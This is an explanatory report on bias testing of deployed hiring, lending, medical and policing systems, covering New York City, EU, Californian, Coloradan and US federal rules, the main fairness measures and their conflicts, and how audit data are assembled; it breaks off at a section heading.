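# Bias testing of deployed AI systems: dated test results and how long they hold

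## What a bias test is and which rules require one

A bias test measures how an automated system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. Employers run such tests on software that screens job applicants, lenders on credit scores, and hospitals on models that predict illness. The test is called a bias audit when an outside party runs it or a law uses that name. Most bias tests are point-in-time tests, which cover one period and one version of the system, with no commitment to repeat them. The organisation may keep the result as a dated record of when the test took place, which period the data came from and which version of the system produced the outputs.

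Suppose an employer uses software to read CVs and recommend people for interview. In March 2026, an auditor reviews the software's past recommendations and finds that it recommended 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. In December, a Black applicant reads the result, now nine months old, on the employer's website before sending in her CV. The figures come from a worked example in *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the text that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) used to put the city's audit law into practice.

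A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable output. In the March test, it was 52 per cent for White applicants and 44 per cent for Black applicants. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The March result is slightly above that threshold.

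It is harder to tell whether the test result holds for her own application. The software is a deployed system, meaning that it is already used on real people. It gives each CV a score, say from 0 to 100, and recommends everyone above a cut-off. If the vendor retrained the scoring model in June, or the employer raised the cut-off from 60 to 70 when applications picked up, she faces a different version of the system than the auditor examined. A frozen model is one that has not changed since the day of the test, and an updated model is one that the vendor has since retrained or adjusted.

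Suppose the model is frozen and the cut-off has not moved. The March ratio can still go out of date, and some arithmetic shows how. A screening tool can make two kinds of error: it can pass over someone who would have done the job well, or recommend someone who would not. Its true-positive rate is the share of good candidates that it recommends, and its false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable candidates that it recommends. The base rate is the share of a group who really are good candidates. Together these quantities fix the selection rate:

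selection rate = (true-positive rate × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In an invented example, the tool recommends 80 per cent of good candidates and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones in each of two groups. In March, the base rate of good candidates is 50 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B, so the selection rates are 50 and 44 per cent and the impact ratio is 0.88. Over the summer, the employer advertises more widely and draws many less experienced applicants from group B, whose base rate falls to 30 per cent. Group B's selection rate drops to 38 per cent and the ratio to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold, although the software and its error rates have not changed. This is a large shift for nine months, but smaller shifts affect the ratio in the same way.

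Drift is change over time in the people, the outcomes or the relation between them that alters how a system performs. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on whatever measure the tester has chosen, and fairness drift is change in that gap. In the example, the gap in selection rates rose from 6 to 12 percentage points, while the gap in true-positive rates stayed at zero. A tester who had recorded only true-positive rates would have seen no fairness drift.

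How soon anyone notices a problem depends on when the organisation tests. A test before launch can catch a problem before it affects anyone, but the tool has no record of use with this employer, so the tester must use artificial data or other organisations' decisions. A yearly or quarterly test can use the tool's real decisions, but it doesn't cover the months between tests. Continuous monitoring recalculates the measure as decisions come in, and could detect the change in group B within weeks if enough people from each group apply. The applicant in December is relying on a periodic test that is nine months old. Whether the employer owed her a more recent test depends on where the job is.

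### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, a summary of the results is public, and candidates have received notice. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Under DCWP's definition, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as each of several other factors.

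For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. An auditor may exclude a category from the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify the omission and still report that category's numbers.

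Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency's answers to common questions, states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a scoring rate of 37.5 per cent for White applicants and 64.2 per cent for Hispanic or Latino applicants, an impact ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaching the law. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and the agency tells employers to consult those when deciding what to do.

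An employer can rely on an audit for one year from the date it was done, but the law does not limit how old the audit's data may be. In one of the agency's examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months, relying on an audit done ten months ago with test data. It needs a new audit twelve months after the old one, not twelve months after it began using the tool. DCWP advises employers that restrict the data to a particular period to explain why, and in another of the rule's examples an employer uses three years of its own decisions. An audit dated March 2026 could therefore include decisions from as early as March 2023, and an applicant reading the results in early 2027 could lawfully be given data on people who applied almost four years before her.

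Those people may also have applied to other companies. Several employers can share one audit of the same tool if each contributes its own past data, or if the employer relying on the audit has never used the tool. The companies need not have hired for the same kind of job. The tool may also have changed since the audit, because the rule sets a one-year limit and has no provision requiring a new audit sooner if the model is retrained. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, the rates and ratios, and the date it began using the tool, but not the tool's version. This is probably the most serious omission for applicants, because without the version they cannot tell whether the audit covers the software now reading their CVs.

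The employer, not the vendor, is responsible, although a vendor may commission an independent audit and offer it to customers. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after last using the tool for an employment decision.

The city's own publications show no change to these requirements in 2026. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the entry for the rule on the city's rules site, gives an effective date of 5 July 2023 and lists no later amendment. The city did enact Local Law 25, printed as New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Enforcement may be getting stricter after a weak start. Hoodline (2026) reported that a state audit of December 2025 found the city had received only two complaints, and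 WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) now advises companies to take stock of their hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty to test "high-risk" systems on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include AI for hiring and for assessing credit. The provider must draw up technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the data used for testing, and the metrics for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts". Test logs and all test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used, explain why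 the chosen metrics suit the system, and describe the changes it makes over the system's life.

The Annex IV documentation is a much better basis than the New York summary for deciding whether an old result still applies, because a reader can match a test report to a version of the system. That reader will normally be a regulator, since the documentation goes to authorities and the Act does not require the provider to post it where a job applicant would find it. Annex IV also does not set a pass mark or an annual deadline.

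Other provisions require providers to keep checking a system. Article 9 requires the provider to run and update a risk-management system throughout the AI system's lifecycle, and to test the AI system before it goes on the market. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs once customers are using it, and Annex IV requires the documentation to include the plan for this monitoring. In principle, the European scheme combines testing before launch with monitoring afterwards, while New York's consists of yearly tests. The European scheme leaves it to the provider's own plan and technical standards to set how often the provider must recompute a fairness gap.

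Those standards are late, and this has delayed the timetable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to National Law Review), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including employment and credit tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish, and that a provider that follows the published standards will be legally presumed to comply. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain the documentation and risk-management duties. The same amending law widened the legal basis on which companies may process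 personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. When an applicant is screened in Paris in December 2026, detailed record-keeping rules are therefore already law, but none of them binds the maker of a hiring tool until about a year later.

### California and Colorado

California's Civil Rights Council amended its employment regulations, effective 1 October 2025, to cover automated-decision systems. Under the regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when a worker or applicant brings a discrimination claim, but the regulations do not require anyone to run a bias test. The points to consider include the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them. Employers must keep automated-decision data, along with other personnel records, for four years.

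In New York, a test result is valid for one year. In California, a result's weight as evidence depends partly on its "recency" and can decline gradually. A court might reasonably give less weight to a March test if the vendor replaced the model in June. California doesn't specify how recent a test must be, which may be part of why PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) calls the state's compliance landscape "increasingly complex".

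Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act weeks before it was due to take effect. The Act would have required deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assess them for discrimination risks at least once a year and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The governor signed the repeal, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

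Colorado's replacement law concentrates on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, none of which is a bias test, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Deployers must keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With an ADMT*, so an investigator may later be able to calculate a test result that nobody calculated at the time. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The state's attorney general has until the same date to adopt rules on disclosure.

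### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute requires a bias test of hiring software. The federal reason to run one has been disparate-impact liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which an employer can lose a case over adverse impact it did not intend. A plaintiff must first show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures supply the four-fifths rule and an accepted method for proving that a procedure is valid. New York modelled its impact ratio on these guidelines.

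Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 rejected disparate-impact liability and led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The opinion also requires the plaintiff to show that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and to identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less unequal outcomes.

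Other agencies have followed. The Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, and in July the Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule for schools. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines too. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, though such dates often slip. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

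Adverse impact still matters in law. The DOJ opinion does not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). State agencies can also still act. National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep analysing their data, but to do so through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. That may be sound advice for employers, but for applicants it means that testing continues and fewer people outside the company see the results.

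The retreat also affects New York's audits. The city's rule takes its race, ethnicity and sex categories from the EEO-1 report, a yearly breakdown of their workforce that larger private employers file with the EEOC. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the report, and on 8 December the commissioners voted two to one to end it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Auditors can keep counting applicants in the same categories, but the city's definition refers to categories that employers are "required" to report, and DCWP may have to rewrite it once that requirement ends.

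The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule | Who must test | How often | What must carry a date or stay on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (in force) | Employer or employment agency, through an independent auditor | Within the year before any use | Audit date, data source, rates and ratios, date of first use; online until six months after last use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products) | Provider | Before sale, then lifecycle risk management and monitoring; no fixed interval | Test logs and reports, dated and signed; system version; later changes |
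| California employment regulations (in force) | Nobody outright; testing counts as evidence | No interval; recency counts | Automated-decision data, for four years |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027, unless delayed) | Nobody | No interval | Deployer's records, for three years |
| US federal law, Title VII (in force) | Nobody outright; private claims remain a reason to test | No interval | Selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, until the EEOC withdraws that requirement |

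## Choosing the fairness measure

New York City's audit rule specifies what a bias test must calculate, but the EU and California let whoever runs the test choose the measure. The choice matters because the same decisions can pass on one measure and fail on another.

Suppose hiring software screens 1,000 people from each of two groups. A person counts as qualified if they would do the job well, though a real employer would not know this in advance.

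| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 260 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 150 |
| All selected | 500 | 410 |

### The measures and their formulas

Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same selection rate:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The software selects 50 per cent of group A and 41 per cent of group B, a fairness gap of 9 percentage points. The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction, P(selected | B) / P(selected | A), where P(selected | A) is the probability that the software selects a member of group A. The ratio is 0.82, so the software passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8.

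Equal opportunity holds when both groups have the same true-positive rate, so that a qualified person's chance of selection does not depend on their group:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

The software selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in group A but only 65 per cent of those in group B. The impact ratio does not reveal this gap because the software also selects 50 more unqualified people from group B than from group A. If it had selected 100 unqualified people from group B, as it did from group A, group B's selection rate would have been 36 per cent and the ratio would have been 0.72, a fail instead of a pass.

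Equalised odds is stricter. It requires equal true-positive rates and also equal false-positive rates:

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

The false-positive rate is 20 per cent in group A (100 of 500) and 25 per cent in group B (150 of 600), so the software fails on both counts.

Predictive parity concerns the people whom the software has selected. It holds when the same share of them is qualified in each group:

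P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

This share is the tool's precision, or positive predictive value. It is 80 per cent in group A (400 of 500) and 63 per cent in group B (260 of 410). A recruiter who noticed the difference might trust the tool's recommendations less for candidates from group B.

The last two measures need scores. Suppose the software gives each person a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the person is qualified, and the employer selects everyone above 0.5. Calibration within groups holds when, for every score s:

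P(qualified | score s, A) = P(qualified | score s, B) = s

Some definitions require only the first equality, so that a score means the same in both groups even if the number is inaccurate. The following scores are consistent with the totals above.

| Score | Group A: people (qualified) | Group B: people (qualified) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 (180) | 20 (18) |
| 0.8 | 200 (160) | 40 (32) |
| 0.6 | 100 (60) | 350 (210) |
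| 0.4 | 100 (40) | 200 (80) |
| 0.2 | 200 (40) | 210 (42) |
| 0.1 | 200 (20) | 180 (18) |

In each group, 60 per cent of the people who score 0.6 are qualified, and the other rows match in the same way, so the software is perfectly fair by this measure.

The scoring rate that Local Law 144 uses for tools that only give scores has this formula:

scoring rate of A = P(score > median of the whole sample | A)

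The median of the 2,000 scores is 0.4. Of the people who score above it, 500 are from group A and 410 are from group B, so the impact ratio is again 0.82. However, the scoring rate does not depend on the employer's own cut-off. An employer with few vacancies might interview only the 400 people from group A and 60 from group B who score 0.8 or more. The impact ratio of those decisions would be 0.15, but the published figure would still be 0.82.

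### Why the measures conflict

A vendor might hope to train the software until it satisfies every measure at once. When base rates differ, arithmetic usually rules this out.

Among the people selected, there are (1 − precision) / precision unqualified people for every qualified one. In a group with base rate p, the qualified people selected make up p × true-positive rate of the whole group, and the unqualified people selected make up (1 − p) × false-positive rate. Putting these together gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to compare the measures:

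false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true-positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate, the second and third factors are equal. The first factor is 1 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so the false-positive rates must differ. Suppose the vendor improves the software until precision and the true-positive rate are both 80 per cent in group B, as they are in group A. Group B's false-positive rate is then 13 per cent, against 20 per cent in group A. If the vendor instead matches group A's true-positive rate of 80 per cent and false-positive rate of 20 per cent, group B's precision is 73 per cent, against 80 per cent in group A. Selection rates also differ, at 50 per cent in group A and 44 per cent in group B.

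Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity (equal precision across groups). Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. If precision and true-positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

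Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no cut-off. They considered calibration within groups together with two "balance" conditions: qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. A short argument shows the problem. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of qualified people, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. If y is the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, then:

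p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore 1 − y = x × (1 − p) / p

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, both equations can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the scores are never wrong. The software in the example is calibrated but imperfect, and its scores for qualified people average 0.70 in group A and 0.53 in group B.

The conflict therefore disappears if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. For yes-or-no decisions, it can also disappear if the tool never selects an unqualified person. Its precision is then 100 per cent and its false-positive rate is zero in every group, and its true-positive rates can match as well. None of these cases is common. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting all three of their fairness conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

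This matters more when the base rates are further apart. The improved version of the software has 80 per cent precision and an 80 per cent true-positive rate in both groups, and the gap in its false-positive rates is 7 points, which many testers would accept. If group B's base rate were 10 per cent instead of 40, the gap would be 18 points.

A tester can also drop one of the requirements, although that may have drawbacks. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) kept calibration but relaxed equalised odds, so that only a weighted sum of the two error rates had to match. The best available method deliberately made predictions worse for randomly chosen people by withholding information about them, which a hospital would probably find hard to explain to a patient.

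### What data each measure needs

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Data needed besides group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 41% | The tool's decisions |
| Scoring rate | 50% | 41% | The tool's scores |
| Precision | 80% | 63% | True outcomes for selected people |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 65% | True outcomes for everyone, including people the tool rejected |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 25% | True outcomes for everyone, including people the tool rejected |
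| Calibration (share qualified at score 0.6) | 60% | 60% | True outcomes at every score |

An employer can calculate selection rates on the day it uses the software, but it has to wait months to learn whether the people it hired were any good, and it may never learn about those it rejected. It can therefore estimate precision from its own staff, but not true-positive rates. Those require a count of all qualified applicants, 500 in group A and 400 in group B, including the 100 and 140 whom the software rejected. Lenders have the same difficulty, since only people who received a loan can default on it. The delay also matters for repeated tests. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) starts from the common situation in which an organisation has past outcomes but new ones are expensive or slow to arrive. Changing base rates can also move precision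 and selection rates while error rates stay the same.

Even complete outcome data can be wrong, because courts and police usually know who was arrested but not who committed a crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. A test that compares the model's predictions with arrests would not detect that error.

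Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a model that used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the model underestimated how ill they were. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, suggest that developers might have caught the problem earlier with a measure that needs no outcome data, such as selection rates (how often the model flags each group). They advise first asking whether the patterns in the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. If they are, error rates and calibration make sense; otherwise, selection rates may be safer, though cruder.

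### Hiring, lending, medicine and policing

The case for using selection rates is strongest in hiring, where outcome data are scarce and often consist of managers' ratings, which may carry the bias the test is meant to detect. Selection rates also match how adverse impact has been measured under US employment law.

The main objection to demographic parity is that it ignores who is qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that an employer could satisfy it by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Software that selected every qualified person and no one else could still fail. In the example, it would select 500 people from group A and 400 from group B, for an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, and with ten fewer qualified people in group B it would fall below the threshold. One comment in New York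 City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* similarly objected that the city's audit equates bias with any difference in scores between groups.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, with lending as a main example. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Perfect prediction always satisfies this measure, so a lender has a reason to collect better information about the groups it predicts badly. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, is harder to defend in lending because approving more people who can't repay could raise a group's approval rate and leave its members worse off. A borrower who defaults pays fees and finds it harder to borrow again.

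There is a strong case for using calibration in medicine, because doctors often act on the predicted risk itself. Matos and colleagues cite heart-disease guidelines that recommend intervention at risk thresholds of 7.5 per cent (intermediate) and 20 per cent (high). If a model predicts a 6 per cent risk for women whose true risk is 9 per cent, their doctors may not offer treatment. Good calibration at the threshold would prevent that error. Equal selection rates would not be a sensible aim where the disease really is more common in one group.

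For policing and pretrial detention, the usual argument is for equal false-positive rates. A false positive means that officers search, or a judge detains, someone who would have done nothing wrong, and it seems unjust for one group to bear more of that burden. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed requiring equal error rates in pretrial risk tools, but the bill did not pass. Calibration is also worth checking. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50 per cent of the time, and men with the same score more than 60 per cent. A judge who treated the two alike would be too harsh on the women.

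Other uses need different measures. Testers of advertising systems compare who actually sees an advertisement, and testers of language models compare answers to paired prompts that differ only in one detail, such as a name.

### When equal performance misleads

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to every measure that averages over people on one side of a cut-off, including selection rates, error rates and precision. In the example, every applicant faces the same cut-off of 0.5 and the scores are accurate in both groups, but the true-positive rates still differ by 15 points because the scores are spread differently. Most of the selected people in group B score 0.6, while most of those in group A score 0.8 or 0.9.

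The problem, known as infra-marginality, came up in research on police stops, including stops in North Carolina, according to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019). Suppose officers search every driver whose chance of carrying a weapon is over 10 per cent. If the drivers searched in one group have a 15 per cent chance and those in the other have a 40 per cent chance, the searches will find weapons at those rates. An observer might conclude that the police search the first group on weaker grounds, although officers applied the same standard to both.

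One remedy is to look only at people near the cut-off. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) defines a decision rule as fair "at the margin" when people who score exactly at the cut-off have the same average outcome in each group. In the hiring example, the people closest above the cut-off score 0.6, and they are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel would go further and judge the rule mainly by whether it applies one cut-off to the best available estimates of risk. They argue that equalizing error rates often means misclassifying people on purpose, which can harm members of every group. In a longer 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues apply the argument to university admissions and find that several popular definitions of fairness would produce a class both less diverse and less well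 prepared than the university could have had.

This is a good reason not to treat every gap as discrimination, but it depends heavily on the words "best available". Group B's scores may bunch in the middle because its members really are middling candidates, or because the software has learned little about the schools and employers on their CVs. In the second case, the low true-positive rate is a sign of a real fault. The scores can be calibrated in either case. In the extreme case, software could ignore the CVs, give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4, and still be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.45, it would select all of group A and nobody from group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a realistic version, in which a bank scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, and so turns down creditworthy applicants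 from minority areas.

Hardt and colleagues proved that any measure based only on groups, predictions and outcomes will give the same result for some pairs of situations with quite different causes, even though people might call one fair and the other unfair. A gap in true-positive rates is therefore better treated as a reason to examine what information the tool uses than as proof that the tool is unfair.

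### The 63 measures in clinical prediction

The measures above are only the best known. Matos and colleagues searched five databases for work on clinical prediction models published between 2014 and 2024, and found 63 fairness measures in 42 articles. Only 19 were designed for health care. Many of the others came from computer science, where researchers had tried them on problems such as reoffending and credit scores.

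The collection was lopsided. Of the 63 measures, 48 compare a model's performance with recorded outcomes and so accept those outcomes as a fair reference. Thirty-three depend on a cut-off, which researchers often choose with no clinical reason. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm:

net benefit = true-positive rate × p − false-positive rate × (1 − p) × w

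The weight w is the odds at the chosen cut-off, so a doctor who would act on a 20 per cent risk counts each false alarm as a quarter of a correct detection. For the hiring figures, a cut-off of 0.5 makes w equal to 1, and net benefit is 0.30 in group A and 0.11 in group B.

Matos and colleagues recommend very few of the measures, and only conditionally. One is subgroup net benefit, if there is a clear clinical rationale. Another compares across subgroups how well the model ranks patients with the disease above those without it, if the tester also checks calibration. They advise caution with equal opportunity and predictive parity. They call equalised odds "inadvisable" despite its wide use, because it merges two error rates into one result that is hard to interpret. That criticism seems fair for a single combined number, and reporting the two rates separately avoids the problem.

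They also found that studies rarely gave confidence intervals, even though some groups are very small, and that little work addressed sample-size requirements. Most measures covered one characteristic at a time, so they could miss a problem specific to older Black women, for example. Few had been properly tested on clinical data.

Many developers do not choose a fairness measure at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness measure.

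### Fixing the choice before seeing the results

The hiring software has a fairness gap of zero on calibration, 5 points on false-positive rates, 9 on selection rates, 15 on true-positive rates and 17 on precision. A vendor who calculates all five first can truthfully publish whichever looks best. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 audits under Local Law 144, cites the term "discrimination-hacking" for this risk. The term is an analogy with running statistical tests until one gives the desired answer. The obvious protection is to write down the measure, the groups and the tolerance before anyone calculates a result.

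The choice of measure should depend on which error does the most harm and what data will be available at each future test. An employer that will never learn how rejected applicants would have performed should not promise to track true-positive rates. It could instead name the impact ratio at its actual cut-off as the main measure and commit to also publishing precision among its hires, whatever the results. The plan must also define the outcome, for example as "still employed after twelve months", because a different definition changes the base rates and everything that depends on them.

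Impact ratios depend on which groups can serve as the comparator. Because the comparator is the group with the highest selection rate, no ratio should exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator. Suppose the hiring example also includes 30 people from group C, of whom the software selects 18, or 60 per cent. Group C makes up 1.5 per cent of the data, so an auditor may leave it out under the city's 2 per cent rule. Group B's impact ratio is 0.82 without group C and 0.68 with it.

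That choice decides whether the software passes a single test, and in a series of tests it can create an apparent trend when the software has not changed. If 50 people from group C apply the following year and the software treats everyone as before, group C rises above the 2 per cent threshold and the auditor has to include it. Group B's published ratio then drops from 0.82 to 0.68, and a reader would naturally conclude that the software had become less fair. A plan that settled in advance how to treat small groups would have avoided this.

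The tolerance is the largest gap that the organisation will accept without acting. The four-fifths rule provides one, but ratios can mislead when rates are very low or very high. Selection rates of 5 and 4 per cent give the same ratio, 0.80, as rates of 50 and 40 per cent, although the gap is 1 point in the first case and 10 in the second. Matos and colleagues note that in medicine the same numerical gap may matter more or less depending on how well the model works overall. For precision, the accuracy of the scores gives some guidance. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for equalising precision between groups, and proves that if the scores are wrong by at most 3 points, for example, the remaining gap is at most 6. With such scores, the method cannot guarantee meeting a tolerance below 6 points.

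An organisation may later have a good reason to change its measure, such as new outcome data. It should then recalculate its earlier test results using the new measure, which it can do only if it has kept the underlying counts for each group.

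## Assembling the data: which people, groups and decisions

The counts in a bias test depend on which decisions and people the tester includes. Two auditors could apply the same formula to the same hiring tool and reach different impact ratios if one used a year of records from one employer and the other used three years of records from twenty.

The fullest evidence on what auditors do in practice comes from New York City, where Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published under Local Law 144 from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours checking careers pages, auditors' websites and search results. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits if the results for each tool and job position count as one audit. The team copied the figures into a dataset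 and compared every entry with the original. The sample covers only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies and leaves out employers that published nothing, so general practice may well be worse than these audits suggest.

### Real decisions or constructed data

New York's rules define "historical data" as data from real use of the tool on applicants or employees, and "test data" as anything else. An auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that phrase or set any standard for test data.

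Gerchick and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. They could not tell which kind the other 9 per cent used. Some of the test data had no connection with the tool's behaviour. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python, and other test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores do not favour any group, so with enough invented applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1, however the real tool behaves.

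The vendor pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games, built its pre-launch test data fairly carefully. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that for each new model, the company assembled a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. It then ran the model on them. Company policy was to launch the model only if every impact ratio was at least 0.8, both when the model passed the top half of players and when it passed the top 30 per cent.

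Equal numbers give the tester enough people in every group, but the people in the bias group had not applied for the job. If a bank later advertises for analysts, its Black and White applicants may differ from each other in ways that past players did not, and the live impact ratio may fall below 0.8. A pre-launch test therefore can't replace one that uses the employer's own applicants.

### The period the data cover

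Collecting data over a long period gives larger groups, but it can hide a recent change. Suppose 1,200 people from each of two groups apply to an employer at a steady rate over a year. The tool selects 50 per cent of group A throughout the year. It selects 45 per cent of group B from January to September, but only 33 per cent from October to December. The impact ratio is 0.84 for the whole year, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but 0.66 for the last three months. An employer could publish both figures with little extra work.

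A new audit does not always use new data. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the previous audit. Another example is a report by HackerRank (2024), a company that sells coding tests to employers. HackerRank ran the bias test on 10 May 2023, on data from November 2022 to February 2023. The auditor signed its opinion on 22 July 2024, when even the most recent data were more than 16 months old.

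Some tools also reuse old information about a person. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results on file for 330 days and used them again if that person applied for another job in that time, so a decision made in November could depend on games played in January. A tester of such a tool needs to know when the applicant supplied the information as well as when the tool made its recommendation.

### Pooling jobs and employers

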